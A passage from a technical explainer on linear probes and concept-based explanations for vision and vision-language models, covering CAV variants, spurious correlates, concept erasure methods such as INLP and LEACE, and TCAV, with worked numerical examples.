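Pahde and colleagues tested this with concepts they could add or remove. They put timestamps on photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped the parts of computer-drawn birds. Each pair of images with and without the concept gave them a true direction. Pattern CAVs were closer to it than classifier CAVs at all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, but classifier CAVs better separated images with the concept from images without it. Measuring closeness to the true direction favors pattern CAVs, because both the pattern CAV and the true direction are differences between representations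 with and without the concept. If an experimenter adds the concept to random images, the two get closer as the number of images grows.

Segmentation CAVs require outlines of the object. The probe is trained to give positive scores to positions inside the outline and negative scores to those outside it, which makes a probe for cars, for example, less likely to respond to the road around them.

All three kinds of CAV can also be translation-invariant, meaning that each channel has the same weight at every position. The probe then can't learn a special rule for the upper corners of an image. Sharing weights in this way is equivalent to averaging each channel over the image before probing, so the probe could miss small objects. But it also has far fewer weights, which gives it fewer chances to fit accidental patterns in 100 training images.

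### Three measures of alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compare these probes with three measures that are meant to capture alignment better than ordinary accuracy does:

- Hard accuracy is accuracy on test images with new backgrounds, taken from random photographs that don't contain the concept.
- The segmentation score is the share of the localization map's positive values that falls inside the object's outline. In the invented car photograph, it is 1.0 / (1.0 + 3.0), or 25%.
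- Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's score depends on changes that leave the concept in place, such as mirroring the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background.

If a change to the image moves its representation by Δz, and v has length 1, the robustness is

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ||Δz||.

For v = (1, 0) and Δz = (3, 4), R is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. An R of 1 means the change does not affect the probe's score.

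| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Pattern | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Classifier, translation-invariant | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Pattern, translation-invariant | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation, translation-invariant | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

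With new backgrounds, the standard classifier probe's score falls from 0.829 to 0.551, where guessing gives 0.5. If the probe still correctly rejected 83% of the images without the object, it would find the object in only about 27% of the images that contain it.

Translation invariance raises the classifier's ordinary accuracy, hard accuracy and segmentation score by about two points each. The translation-invariant segmentation probe has the best hard accuracy, 0.607, but its ordinary accuracy is 12 points below the translation-invariant classifier's. Averaging the classifier and segmentation directions is a reasonable compromise. With translation invariance, the averaged probe keeps ordinary accuracy at 0.848 and has a hard accuracy of 0.586.

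### How much of the drop is misalignment?

The fall in accuracy is large enough to be worrying, but pasting an object into a new scene changes more than its surroundings. It also leaves abrupt edges and mismatched lighting, as replacing superpixels does in the odd-man-out task. ResNet50 may represent a pasted object differently from one in an ordinary photograph, in which case even a perfectly aligned probe would be less accurate.

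The segmentation probes' results suggest that this matters. These probes are trained to respond to the object and not to its surroundings, yet the better one is right only 60.7% of the time. Part of the drop may be a readout failure, because the researchers included any kind of object that covers at least 1% of the image, and some of the objects are small.

A better control would paste each horse onto a different pasture. This would keep the edges and mismatched lighting but restore the usual surroundings. The difference in accuracy between horses on new pastures and horses on random backgrounds would measure how much the probe relies on pasture.

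Segmentation probes have an advantage on the segmentation score, because they are trained to do almost exactly what it measures. The score also depends on object size. A probe that responds equally everywhere scores 25% if the object covers a quarter of the image and 1% if it covers a hundredth. Without knowing the objects' average size, it's hard to tell whether 0.161 is poor or decent. The ranking of the two classifier probes is more informative, because neither was trained on outlines.

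A more serious problem with augmentation robustness is that a random direction would score about 0.997 on average, better than any of the study's probes that have separate weights for each position. For an ordinary 224-pixel image, the layer has 100,352 coordinates, and a random direction in a space that large is almost perpendicular to any given change. A high value is therefore no evidence of alignment unless the probe also detects the concept.

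None of the three measures would detect a correlate that is part of the object itself. The segmentation probes for cars mostly responded to shiny metal, which stays inside the car's outline and is still there when the background changes. A probe for shiny metal can therefore do well on all three measures, even though it may also respond to kettles. The only remedy is to include objects that share the correlate among the negative examples. For a car probe, the negative examples would include photographs of kettles and fridges as well as empty roads.

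### Why pattern CAVs do badly here

Pattern CAVs came closest to the true direction in Pahde and colleagues' experiments but have the lowest hard accuracy in the table. The difference is probably due to the images, because averaging cancels out features that are equally common in both groups but keeps any that are more common in one.

In the opening example, pasture appears in 90% of the photographs with a horse and 10% of those without. If each feature adds a fixed vector to the representation, then

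μ⁺ − μ⁻ = horse + (0.9 − 0.1) × pasture = horse + 0.8 × pasture.

More photographs with the same proportions won't change the 0.8. A classifier can do better because larger training sets contain more exceptions, such as empty pastures and horses on beaches, from which it can learn that pasture is an unreliable sign of a horse. Consistent with this, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that classifier and segmentation probes became more accurate when the training set grew from 10 to 250 images, while pattern probes did not.

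*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also notes that if the labels for an artefact are correlated with other concepts, the pattern CAV points towards a mixture of the artefact and those concepts. The study therefore recommends computing the pattern CAV from images of a single class. This works for an artefact such as a timestamp, which can appear on some photographs of a class and not on others.

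Another approach is to train the directions for several concepts together and add a penalty when they aren't perpendicular. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) does this so that researchers can add or remove one concept without affecting others correlated with it. But the penalty only applies to concepts that researchers have labelled, so it can't separate horses from pasture if nobody has labelled pasture.

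### Changing the correlation but not the encoder

The strongest evidence that a probe relies on a correlate comes from experiments that control the correlation. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on skin photographs that included melanomas. They then made test sets by adding a dark ring, like the view through a microscope lens, to some of the melanoma photographs. None of the training photographs had this ring.

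Across nine image collections, the correlation between the ring and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's score for the ring in the classifier's last two layers rose with it, reaching 12% of the combined score for the 18 artefacts and classes in the comparison. The classifier was the same throughout, so the rise must come from the images. The probe probably came to predict the ring more and more by detecting melanoma, which the classifier does represent.

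Rane and colleagues propose measuring how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. When two concepts could explain the same variation, their method attributes it to the stronger one. It attributed less than 1% of the variation to the ring in all nine collections. The method can also measure how much variation the listed concepts leave unexplained, which is a useful sign that something may be missing from the list, although it doesn't identify what.

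Weaker correlations may do little harm. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that probes identified known concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts in the training data exceeded about 0.5. The correlation between horse and pasture in the horse example is 0.8, well above that level. Ordinary photographs also contain many correlates, and a probe can combine grass, fences and open sky even if each is only weakly correlated with horses.

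An experimenter who suspects a particular correlate can remove the correlation from the training images. If the training set has 25 photographs each of horses on pastures, horses elsewhere, empty pastures and other scenes, pasture doesn't help predict whether a photograph contains a horse. Reporting test accuracy separately for the same four groups shows whether the probe still relies on pasture. A probe that detected only pasture would score 100% on horses on pastures and on other scenes, and 0% on horses elsewhere and empty pastures.

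## Does the network use the property that the probe finds?

A probe that responds to horses on beaches but not to empty pastures has probably found the right property, but the network may not use that property. Suppose a classifier's last representation has ten numbers, and the final layer gives the tenth a weight of zero for every class. If the tenth number records whether the image contains a horse, a probe can detect horses perfectly, but replacing that number with noise would not change any of the classifier's answers.

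To test whether the network uses the property, researchers erase it from the representation and measure how the network's output changes. This is hard to do well because a network can store the same property in several places, and erasing every copy may also remove other information that the output depends on.

### Projecting out the probe's direction

The simplest method removes the direction that a linear probe found. If the probe's weights are w, the experimenter multiplies every representation z by the matrix

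P = I − wwᵀ / ||w||²,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it is. Multiplying this out gives

Pz = z − (w·z / ||w||²) w.

The weighted sum w·Pz is then zero for every image, so the probe gives all of them the same score.

In the stripes example, w = (1.2, 1.6) and ||w||² = 4. The striped training photograph at (7, 1) has w·z = 10, so the projection subtracts 2.5 × (1.2, 1.6) = (3, 4) and moves it to (4, −3). The other striped photograph moves from (−1, 7) to (−4, 3). The two plain photographs are already at those points and don't move, because w·z = 0 for both. After the projection, no probe of any kind can distinguish the striped training photographs from the plain ones.

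*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which projecting out a probe's direction does not remove the property. A network stores two copies of a yes-or-no property y, which equals 1 or −1, so its representation is h = (y, y). A probe with weights w = (1, 0) uses only the first copy. Projecting out w leaves (0, y), so the old probe can no longer decode y, but a new one with weights (0, 1) decodes it perfectly.

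| Copy that later layers use | Output after the projection | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| First | Wrong | Still perfect |
| Second | Unchanged | Still perfect |

An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude from the first case that the network needs y and from the second that it doesn't. Neither conclusion follows, because y was available throughout.

The example assumes that the probe gives the second copy zero weight. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would give two exact copies equal weight, w = (1, 1), and projecting out that direction leaves (0, 0). But if one copy is noisier, the probe puts more weight on the cleaner one, and some of the noisier copy remains after the projection.

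### Does a new probe recover?

The remedy is to train a new probe on the altered representations before interpreting any change in the output. Jiang did this with small sequence models, which process strings of symbols rather than images. The model tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (parity) in one task, and how deeply brackets are nested in another.

After Jiang removed one direction, a newly trained probe was within 0.02 of the original probe accuracy in 58 of 60 trained models. For a transformer on the bracket task, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the removal, but the transformer's accuracy on the task fell by close to a third. On parity, removing one direction reduced task accuracy by at most 4.9%, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the models don't use parity.

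Researchers often rescale the coordinates to have the same spread before they train a probe, then divide each weight by the coordinate's original spread to get a direction in the unscaled representation. This direction can lie almost entirely along a coordinate that barely varies, so projecting it out changes the representation very little. For example, if two coordinates have spreads of 10 and 0.1 and the probe gives both a weight of 1 after rescaling, the division produces weights of 0.1 and 10.

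### Removing every direction a probe can find

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) projects out a series of directions instead of just one. The experimenter trains a linear probe, projects out its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. The removed directions span a subspace.

Deleting many directions can harm a network whatever they contain, so the experimenter also needs to delete a random subspace of the same size. Jiang made this comparison with two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after training them further on the two tasks. Each had 768 coordinates in the layer under test, and the procedure could remove up to 256 directions. The table gives the relative loss of accuracy,

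(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

| Model and task | Accuracy of a new probe | Chance | Loss, INLP | Loss, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, parity | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba, parity | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia, brackets | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba, brackets | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

A loss of 0.71 would reduce a model's accuracy on parity from 98% to about 64%. On that task, deleting a random subspace does much less damage than deleting the one the probe finds. On brackets, deleting a random third of Pythia's layer already destroys much of its performance, so Pythia's loss of 0.92 is less informative than it looks.

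The erasure was also incomplete, since new probes' accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 training runs. Jiang therefore treats the losses as lower bounds on the loss from full erasure. That claim is too strong, because the deleted directions may contain other information that the model needs, and a random subspace of the same size is unlikely to contain as much of it.

A more basic limit is that the property in these experiments is the correct answer itself. On parity, the probes were in the last few layers, so removing what they found removes the answer just before the model outputs it, and a large loss is expected. Texture or depth is usually only one of many properties that contribute to a vision network's answer, so there is no reason to expect losses of 0.7 or more when researchers erase it.

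Linear erasure can miss information that a model still uses. In one training run of a smaller Mamba model, removing 23 directions from the last layer reduced a new probe's score on parity to 0.514, about the same as guessing, but the model still solved the task. The model's output depends entirely on that layer, so the layer must still have encoded the answer in a form that linear probes can't detect.

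### Erasing in one step

INLP often has to remove dozens of directions, even for a simple property. *LEACE* (2023) explains why. It proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by cross-entropy or any other convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average representation. For a yes-or-no property, the two averages differ by a single vector, δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ (the pattern CAV from the previous section), so removing that one direction is enough. INLP projects out a classifier's weights, which usually point in a different direction from δ. This leaves part of the difference between the averages, and the next probe finds it.

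The LEACE method (short for least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no property, its formula reduces to

r(z) = z − [a·(z − μ) / (a·δ)] δ, with a = Σ⁻¹δ.

Here μ is the average of all the representations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The vector a points in the same direction as the weights of a standard linear classifier, so those weights determine how much to remove from each image. The difference between the averages determines the direction in which to remove it.

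In the earlier example, the representation's first number is stripes plus brightness and its second is brightness alone. Stripes is +1 for a striped photograph and −1 for a plain one, and brightness is +2 or −2. A linear classifier has weights along (1, −1), but δ points along (1, 0).

| Photograph | Before | After one INLP step | After two | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, bright | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
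| Striped, dark | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−2, −2) |
| Plain, bright | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Plain, dark | (−3, −2) | (−2.5, −2.5) | (0, 0) | (−2, −2) |

After one INLP step, a new probe can still rank striped photographs above plain ones with an AUC of 0.75. The second step removes the stripes completely, but it also removes the brightness. If later layers needed only brightness, removing both would make it look as though they needed stripes. LEACE removes the stripes and keeps the brightness.

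The same thing seems to happen in real networks. Language researchers call such erasure experiments amnesic probing. *LEACE* repeats an earlier experiment of this kind on BERT, with 18 parts of speech. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and probes still did better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the choice of method changed the conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech.

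The choice of erasure method also changes the size of the measured effect. Erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older linear method that doesn't account for correlated features. Random erasure left the loss at 0.69, so the model clearly depends on something that the erasure removed, but using only the older method would have greatly overstated that dependence.

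Equal averages don't guarantee that a property is gone. In the example of the two coloured balls, the same-colour and different-colour pictures both average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, and the product of the two numbers would still show whether the colours match. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can remain informative, as measured by AUC, when the averages are equal. If four striped photographs score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and four plain ones all score 0, both groups average 0, but the AUC is 0.75.

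### Amnesic visual probing

*Which Visual Features Impact the Performance of Target Task in Self-supervised Learning?* (Oleszkiewicz, Basaj and colleagues, 2022) applied amnesic probing to images, using the four self-supervised encoders from the visual-word studies and a vocabulary of 50 visual words.

The researchers first asked 97 volunteers what made each word distinctive. For each word in their questionnaire, participants looked at 12 superpixels and rated the importance of brightness, colour, texture, lines, two-dimensional shape and three-dimensional form from 1 to 7. For each feature, the researchers used INLP to remove the five highest-rated words from the encoder's 2,048-number representation. They then trained a linear classifier to predict ImageNet classes from the result and compared it with one trained on the original representation.

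The table shows how many percentage points top-5 accuracy fell after each removal. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the correct class is among the classifier's five best guesses.

| Encoder | Accuracy before | Brightness | Colour | Texture | Lines | Shape | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 82.5% | 3.09 | 4.27 | 3.84 | 4.04 | 2.98 | 4.73 |
| SimCLR v2 | 86.0% | 2.00 | 2.44 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
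| BYOL | 86.5% | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.35 | 2.75 | 2.36 | 3.49 |
| SwAV | 92.4% | 2.20 | 2.94 | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.00 | 2.09 |

Oleszkiewicz and colleagues emphasise that removing form lowers performance much more than removing texture. Averaged over the four encoders, performance drops by 3.2 points without form and 2.3 points without texture. But removing colour lowers performance slightly more than removing form, and removing two-dimensional shape lowers it slightly less than removing texture, so the results don't support a general preference for shape over texture. The word lists can also overlap. For example, participants rated a word meaning "like grass" highly for both colour and texture.

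The losses correlated only weakly with how well probes had decoded the same words. The correlation ranged from 0.14 for SimCLR v2 to 0.52 for MoCo v1, so decodability accounts for between 2% and 27% of the variation in the losses. In SimCLR v2, words associated with lines and with forms were about equally decodable, but removing the forms caused larger losses. This is decent evidence that a high probe score is a poor guide to a property's importance for classification, although noise in either measure would also weaken the correlation.

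The researchers report neither a comparison with deleting random subspaces of equal size nor the number of directions they deleted for each word. INLP needs more rounds to remove a word that the encoder stores in many directions, so the classifier may lose more accuracy just because INLP deleted more of the representation. Jiang's results on parity suggest that random deletions can be almost harmless, so adding the control might not change much. The greater danger is that the deleted directions also encode correlated concepts, so removing "fur" probably removes much of "animal" too.

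Training a new classifier after each removal also changes what the experiment measures. Suppose the original classifier recognises wolves by their fur. If the new one can recognise them equally well by their ears, accuracy won't fall when fur is removed. The losses in accuracy therefore measure whether a word is replaceable. Finding out what the original classifier used would require keeping its weights fixed. The object-grouping experiment has the same limitation, because researchers retrained the segmentation heads after shuffling part of each patch token.

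### Race in chest X-rays

In medicine, it matters whether a network uses a property that can be decoded from it. *Reading Race* (2021) reports that neural networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, with AUCs of 0.91 for Asian patients, 0.95 for Black patients and 0.94 for White patients in one collection. Diseases that are more common in one group don't seem to explain this. The networks did about as well on patients with no recorded disease, and models that received only the diagnoses reached AUCs of just 0.52 to 0.61 across two collections. Removing information about bone density also made no difference to the networks' performance.

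These checks rule out some correlates, but they concern networks trained to predict race, whereas a hospital would use a network trained to detect disease. *Reading Race* also tested whether the representations of such a network are useful for predicting race, which is a form of probing. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) argues that successful probing doesn't establish that the network uses race in its diagnoses. If features related to race are easier to extract than signs of disease, the network may learn an undesirable shortcut and predict disease from those features. But probes can decode some properties even from untrained encoders, so a high score is possible whether or not the network uses race.

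Erasing race from the representation could wrongly suggest either that the network uses race or that it doesn't. Suppose a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another, and the representation is a single number that equals 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. The group averages are 0.3 and 0.1. A linear eraser has to make these averages equal, which it can only do here by setting the number to the same value for everyone. This would remove the diagnosis, even though the network never used race.

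This may be avoidable with more coordinates. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a method that removes linear information about a property while preserving the covariance between the representation and the correct answer to the task.

Erasure can also leave race decodable among patients with the same diagnosis. Suppose half of each group is sick. Among healthy patients, one coordinate averages +1 for the first group and −1 for the second, and among sick patients the signs are reversed. Both groups average 0 overall, so LEACE would leave the coordinate unchanged, but a probe restricted to healthy patients could use it to tell the groups apart. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure across the whole dataset from erasure within each class.

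An experiment in *LEACE* suggests that the gap in a classifier's performance between women and men is a more useful measure than its overall accuracy. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and tested how well a classifier predicted each person's profession from them. The gap was the difference between women and men in how often the classifier correctly recognised members of a profession. With the classifier's weights fixed, erasing gender reduced accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, but reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Training a new classifier on the erased representations brought accuracy back up to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158.

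The same design would suit X-rays. The experimenter would erase race from the disease detector's representation, keep its final layer fixed, and check whether the difference in missed diagnoses between groups shrinks more than it does after a random erasure of the same size. If it clearly does, that would be much better evidence that the detector uses race than any probe score, as long as the erasure preserves the signs of disease.

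### Where does a vision-language model go wrong?

In a vision-language model, a projector converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model accepts. When the model answers a question about a picture incorrectly, it may have lacked the necessary information from the start, or it may have had the information and not used it. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by training probes at each stage.

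Theodoridis and colleagues did this with their simulated street scenes. They call an error perceptual if the property isn't linearly decodable from the model's last layer, and cognitive if it is. InternVL3.5's failure to identify the truck's blinker is a cognitive error.

The model can fail this way even though only one linear step separates the last layer from the answer. Suppose the choice is between "left" and "right", and the model's output weights for these words are u_L and u_R. The model answers "left" when (u_L − u_R)·z is positive, while the probe uses w·z + b. If the blinker changes the representation mainly along w, and w is nearly perpendicular to u_L − u_R, the probe will succeed and the model will perform at about chance. Training on hundreds of labelled trucks also gave the probe an advantage.

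The blinker question also shows how easily a probe's results can lead researchers to blame the wrong stage. Probes on the average patch token scored close to chance throughout the image encoders. In the middle layers of the language models, chance-corrected accuracy (0% for guessing, 100% for perfect) rose from about 10% to 90% at short distances. Theodoridis and colleagues then averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and gave the probe both vectors. At 5 metres, this raised chance-corrected accuracy to about 85% in Ovis2.5's encoder and 73% in Qwen3-VL's. The encoders had therefore preserved the blinker's position, which was lost when the patch tokens were averaged over the whole image.

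*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tests three models on scatter plots with up to 16 coloured shapes. All three always counted a single point correctly but never counted 16 correctly. Two were also poor at listing the points' coordinates. Yet linear probes decoded each point's position from all three image encoders with 100% accuracy on combinations of coordinates that were not in the training set.

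Probe accuracy was lower in the language models. In LLaVA-OneVision it dropped sharply and didn't recover. Giving that model and LLaMA-3.2 the correct coordinates in words substantially improved their answers on most of the basic tasks. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the transfer from the encoder to the language model. The improvement with correct coordinates is stronger evidence for this than the probe results, because it shows that the language models can often do the remaining steps. An untrained encoder might also score highly on the probes, as with the foveated probe's drawn images, and the researchers caution that a probe may use features that the model ignores.

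Activation patching tests more directly whether the model uses the property. It involves running the model on two plots and copying part of the encoder's representation from the first run into the second. If the model then gives the answer for the first plot, the copied part affects the output. Copying only the patch tokens that contained the points worked every time at the very start of the encoder, where it amounts to swapping the points in the image. It worked less often in deeper layers, where copying the whole layer worked better than copying either the points' tokens or all the others. The information the model uses therefore spreads beyond the patches where the points are. But patching copies everything in a token, including the point's colour and shape, so it can't isolate position the way erasure is meant to.

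*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) also compares an image encoder with a model's answers, but less convincingly. Zhang blurred the part of each picture that mattered for the question and selected 83 cases in which the blur hardly affected one model's output. Linear probes on the encoders of six models distinguished blurred pictures from the originals with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' most likely answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports the difference, about 66 to 71 percentage points, as a gap between encoder and language model.

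That number is inflated. A probe that guesses is right half the time, so even an encoder that kept no information about the blur would produce a gap of 0.5 if the answers never changed. The probe also detects blur, not the property the question is about. A blurred dog may still be recognisable, in which case the answer should stay the same. On one benchmark about whether objects are present, in the fifth of questions where blurring had the least effect, Qwen3-VL got only 10.5% wrong.

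### When the encoder is at fault

Some errors seem to start in the image encoder. Theodoridis and colleagues found that most of the difference between near and distant objects arose there. For trucks 20 metres away or more, probes couldn't reliably decode the blinker at any stage, even when they received the left and right parts of the image separately. Errors can also start in the projector. In InternVL3.5, but not in the other models, the projector sharply reduced the probes' accuracy on which way a pedestrian or bicycle was facing.

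A low probe score in the encoder doesn't prove that the encoder lost the information, though. For pedestrians at 50 metres, chance-corrected accuracy in Ovis2.5 rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model. The language model gets all its information about the scene from the encoder and projector, and the question doesn't reveal whether a pedestrian is there. The encoder must therefore have preserved more about distant pedestrians than the probes on its averaged tokens could decode.

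The same could be true of the distant blinkers, which cover very few patches, so an attentive probe would be a fairer test. If it also failed at 20 metres, but a small classifier trained on close crops of the original pictures succeeded, the encoder would almost certainly be at fault.

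## How do probes relate to concept-based explanations?

Concept-based explanations try to account for a network's answers using concepts that people recognise, such as blinkers, stripes or wheels. For example, InternVL3.5 made its mistake about the truck because it did not use the side of the blinker, even though this was decodable from its last layer.

Many concept-based explanations start from the same linear classifier as a probe. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) treat the classifier's accuracy as evidence that the network has learned a concept, and use the vector normal to its decision boundary as the concept activation vector (CAV). The accuracy shows whether the concept is decodable. To explain an answer, researchers need the CAV to see how the answer changes when the representation moves along it.

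Kim and colleagues used their classifiers for both probing and concept-based explanation. The classifiers detected colours well in every layer and objects better in later layers, which is an ordinary probing result. The researchers then used the vectors from these classifiers to estimate how each concept affects the network's class scores.

### From single units to directions

Network Dissection (2017), one of the earliest concept-based methods, does not train a classifier. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes it as matching concepts that people have outlined in images to the single channels whose responses are most similar. A channel outputs a grid of values, so one can mark the area where it responds strongly and calculate that area's intersection over union (IoU) with the outlined area.

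If a channel responds strongly to 20,000 pixels across a dataset, horses cover 30,000, and 10,000 pixels belong to both, the two areas cover 40,000 pixels in total. Their intersection over union (IoU) is 10,000 / 40,000 = 0.25. The channel gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU.

This amounts to a probe with a weight of 1 on one channel and 0 on all the others, so it can miss a concept that the network spreads over several channels, like the stripes in the first section's example. Net2Vec (2018) instead learns one weight per channel and uses the weighted sum to predict where in the image the concept is. Its weight vector is similar to a CAV, except that a CAV is trained to classify whole images rather than to outline the concept within them. Neither method measures what the concept contributes to the network's answer.

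### A TCAV score, step by step

TCAV (Testing with CAVs) adds that measurement. For one class, say zebras, the analyst trains a CAV v of length 1 and computes its sensitivity for every zebra photograph:

S = ∇h(z) · v.

Here h is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from the representation z. The gradient ∇h lists how quickly that score rises with each coordinate of z, so S is how quickly the score rises along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

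The unit normal from the stripes example is v = (0.6, 0.8), and t = v·z is the amount of stripes in the representation. In this invented network, the zebra score is h = 4t − t². It is highest at t = 2, perhaps because very dense stripes look less like a zebra's. The gradient is (4 − 2t)v, so S = 4 − 2t.

| Zebra photograph | Stripes, t | Sensitivity, S | Zebra score | Zebra score without stripes |
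|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 3 | 1.75 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 1.0 | 2 | 3.00 | 0 |
| (2.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 3.75 | 0 |
| (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | −1 | 3.75 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 3.0 | −2 | 3.00 | 0 |

S is positive for three of the five photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.6.

The TCAV score uses only the sign of S, although Kim and colleagues note that one could use its size too. This is a serious limitation near the output. If the class score is a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates, the gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. A concept that barely affects the class score can then get the same TCAV score as one that determines it.

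### What the significance test rules out

To filter out meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues train each one repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images as negative examples each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test rejected it.

A score can be statistically significant even when the effect is small. With 500 runs, an average of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, t is 0.02 / (0.1/√500) = 4.5, well above the usual cut-off. The runs also share the same concept images, so if all the striped photographs are brightly lit, every run can pick up the lighting. Even a random set of photographs could pass if the analyst used it as the "concept" in all 500 runs, because its peculiarities would recur each time. *Explaining Explainability*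 (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as a comparison with random vectors. Comparing the score with those of CAVs from many different random sets is safer, though it doesn't rule out correlates such as lighting.

The best evidence that TCAV can track what a network uses comes from an experiment with captions. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each had relied on them. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but some relied more on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched this pattern. By contrast, 50 people who judged the same question from saliency maps, which show how much each pixel matters, were right 52% of the time, compared with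 50% for guessing.

This is encouraging, but a caption is much easier to separate from a picture than fur is from an animal. The published comparison also covers only two classes.

### Why sensitivity differs from the effect of erasure

In the table, erasing the stripes sets t to 0 and reduces every zebra score to 0. The network therefore depends on stripes for all five photographs, although the TCAV score is only 0.6. Adding a few stripes to the last photograph would lower its score, but removing them all would also lower it, by 3. The first photograph has the highest sensitivity, but erasure lowers its score the least because it has few stripes.

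The two measures are more closely related when the class score is a weighted sum. Removing the direction v then lowers the score by S × t, the sensitivity times the amount of the concept. A photograph without stripes has t = 0, so removing v doesn't change its score, but its sensitivity is the same as any other photograph's. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, similarly prove that for sets of concepts whose contributions add up, removing a concept gives the same contribution as multiplying its gradient by its activation. With a curved score like the one in the table, S × t and the effect of the concept on the score can even have opposite signs. For the last photograph, S × t is −6, but the stripes add 3 to the score.

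Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* that an answer's sensitivity to a concept doesn't show whether the concept is necessary or sufficient for that answer. Erasing one concept at a time can also miss that an answer depends on several. If a network answers "zebra" whenever it detects stripes or a stiff mane, erasing one doesn't change the answer as long as the network still detects the other.

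Their method therefore searches for two kinds of minimal set. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the answer when everything else on the list is erased. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the answer. For the zebra network, {stripes} and {mane} are both abductive explanations, and {stripes, mane} is the contrastive one. Twenty concepts have over a million subsets, so Canizales and colleagues speed up the search by assuming that if the network still gives its original answer, restoring an erased concept won't change that answer.

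For some ship photographs in their study, the concept "harbour" alone was sufficient. This suggests the network relies on the surroundings, but the direction for "harbour" comes from captions that CLIP processed. Harbours usually contain ships, so the direction may partly represent "ship". The explanation's accuracy depends on how closely the direction matches the concept it is named after.

### Concepts without a single direction

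A CAV assumes that a concept corresponds to one direction. In the example of the two coloured balls, the same-colour pictures lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with the different-colour pictures at the other two corners of the square, so no direction works. Concept activation regions (2022) replace the linear classifier with a kernel classifier, which scores a new representation by its similarity to labelled examples. A simple version is

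score(z) = Σ yᵢ exp(−||z − zᵢ||²),

where yᵢ is +1 for examples with the concept and −1 for the rest. Each same-colour picture scores about 0.96 and each different-colour picture about −0.96, so the classifier is right about all four.

The concept is now a region, so there is no single vector v to move along. One can instead measure what share of a class's images fall inside the region, but this only shows association. Even if every zebra photograph falls inside the region for "grass", the network may ignore grass when it identifies zebras. The more flexible classifier also brings back the problem of probes that learn too much by themselves.

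### Building the concepts in

A concept bottleneck model is trained on human-supplied labels for concepts as well as classes, so the concepts don't have to be found afterwards. The network first predicts the concepts, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. For a bird, it might predict wing colour and beak shape before naming the species. If the last step is a weighted sum, each concept's contribution is its weight times its predicted value, so calculating it doesn't require gradients or erasure.

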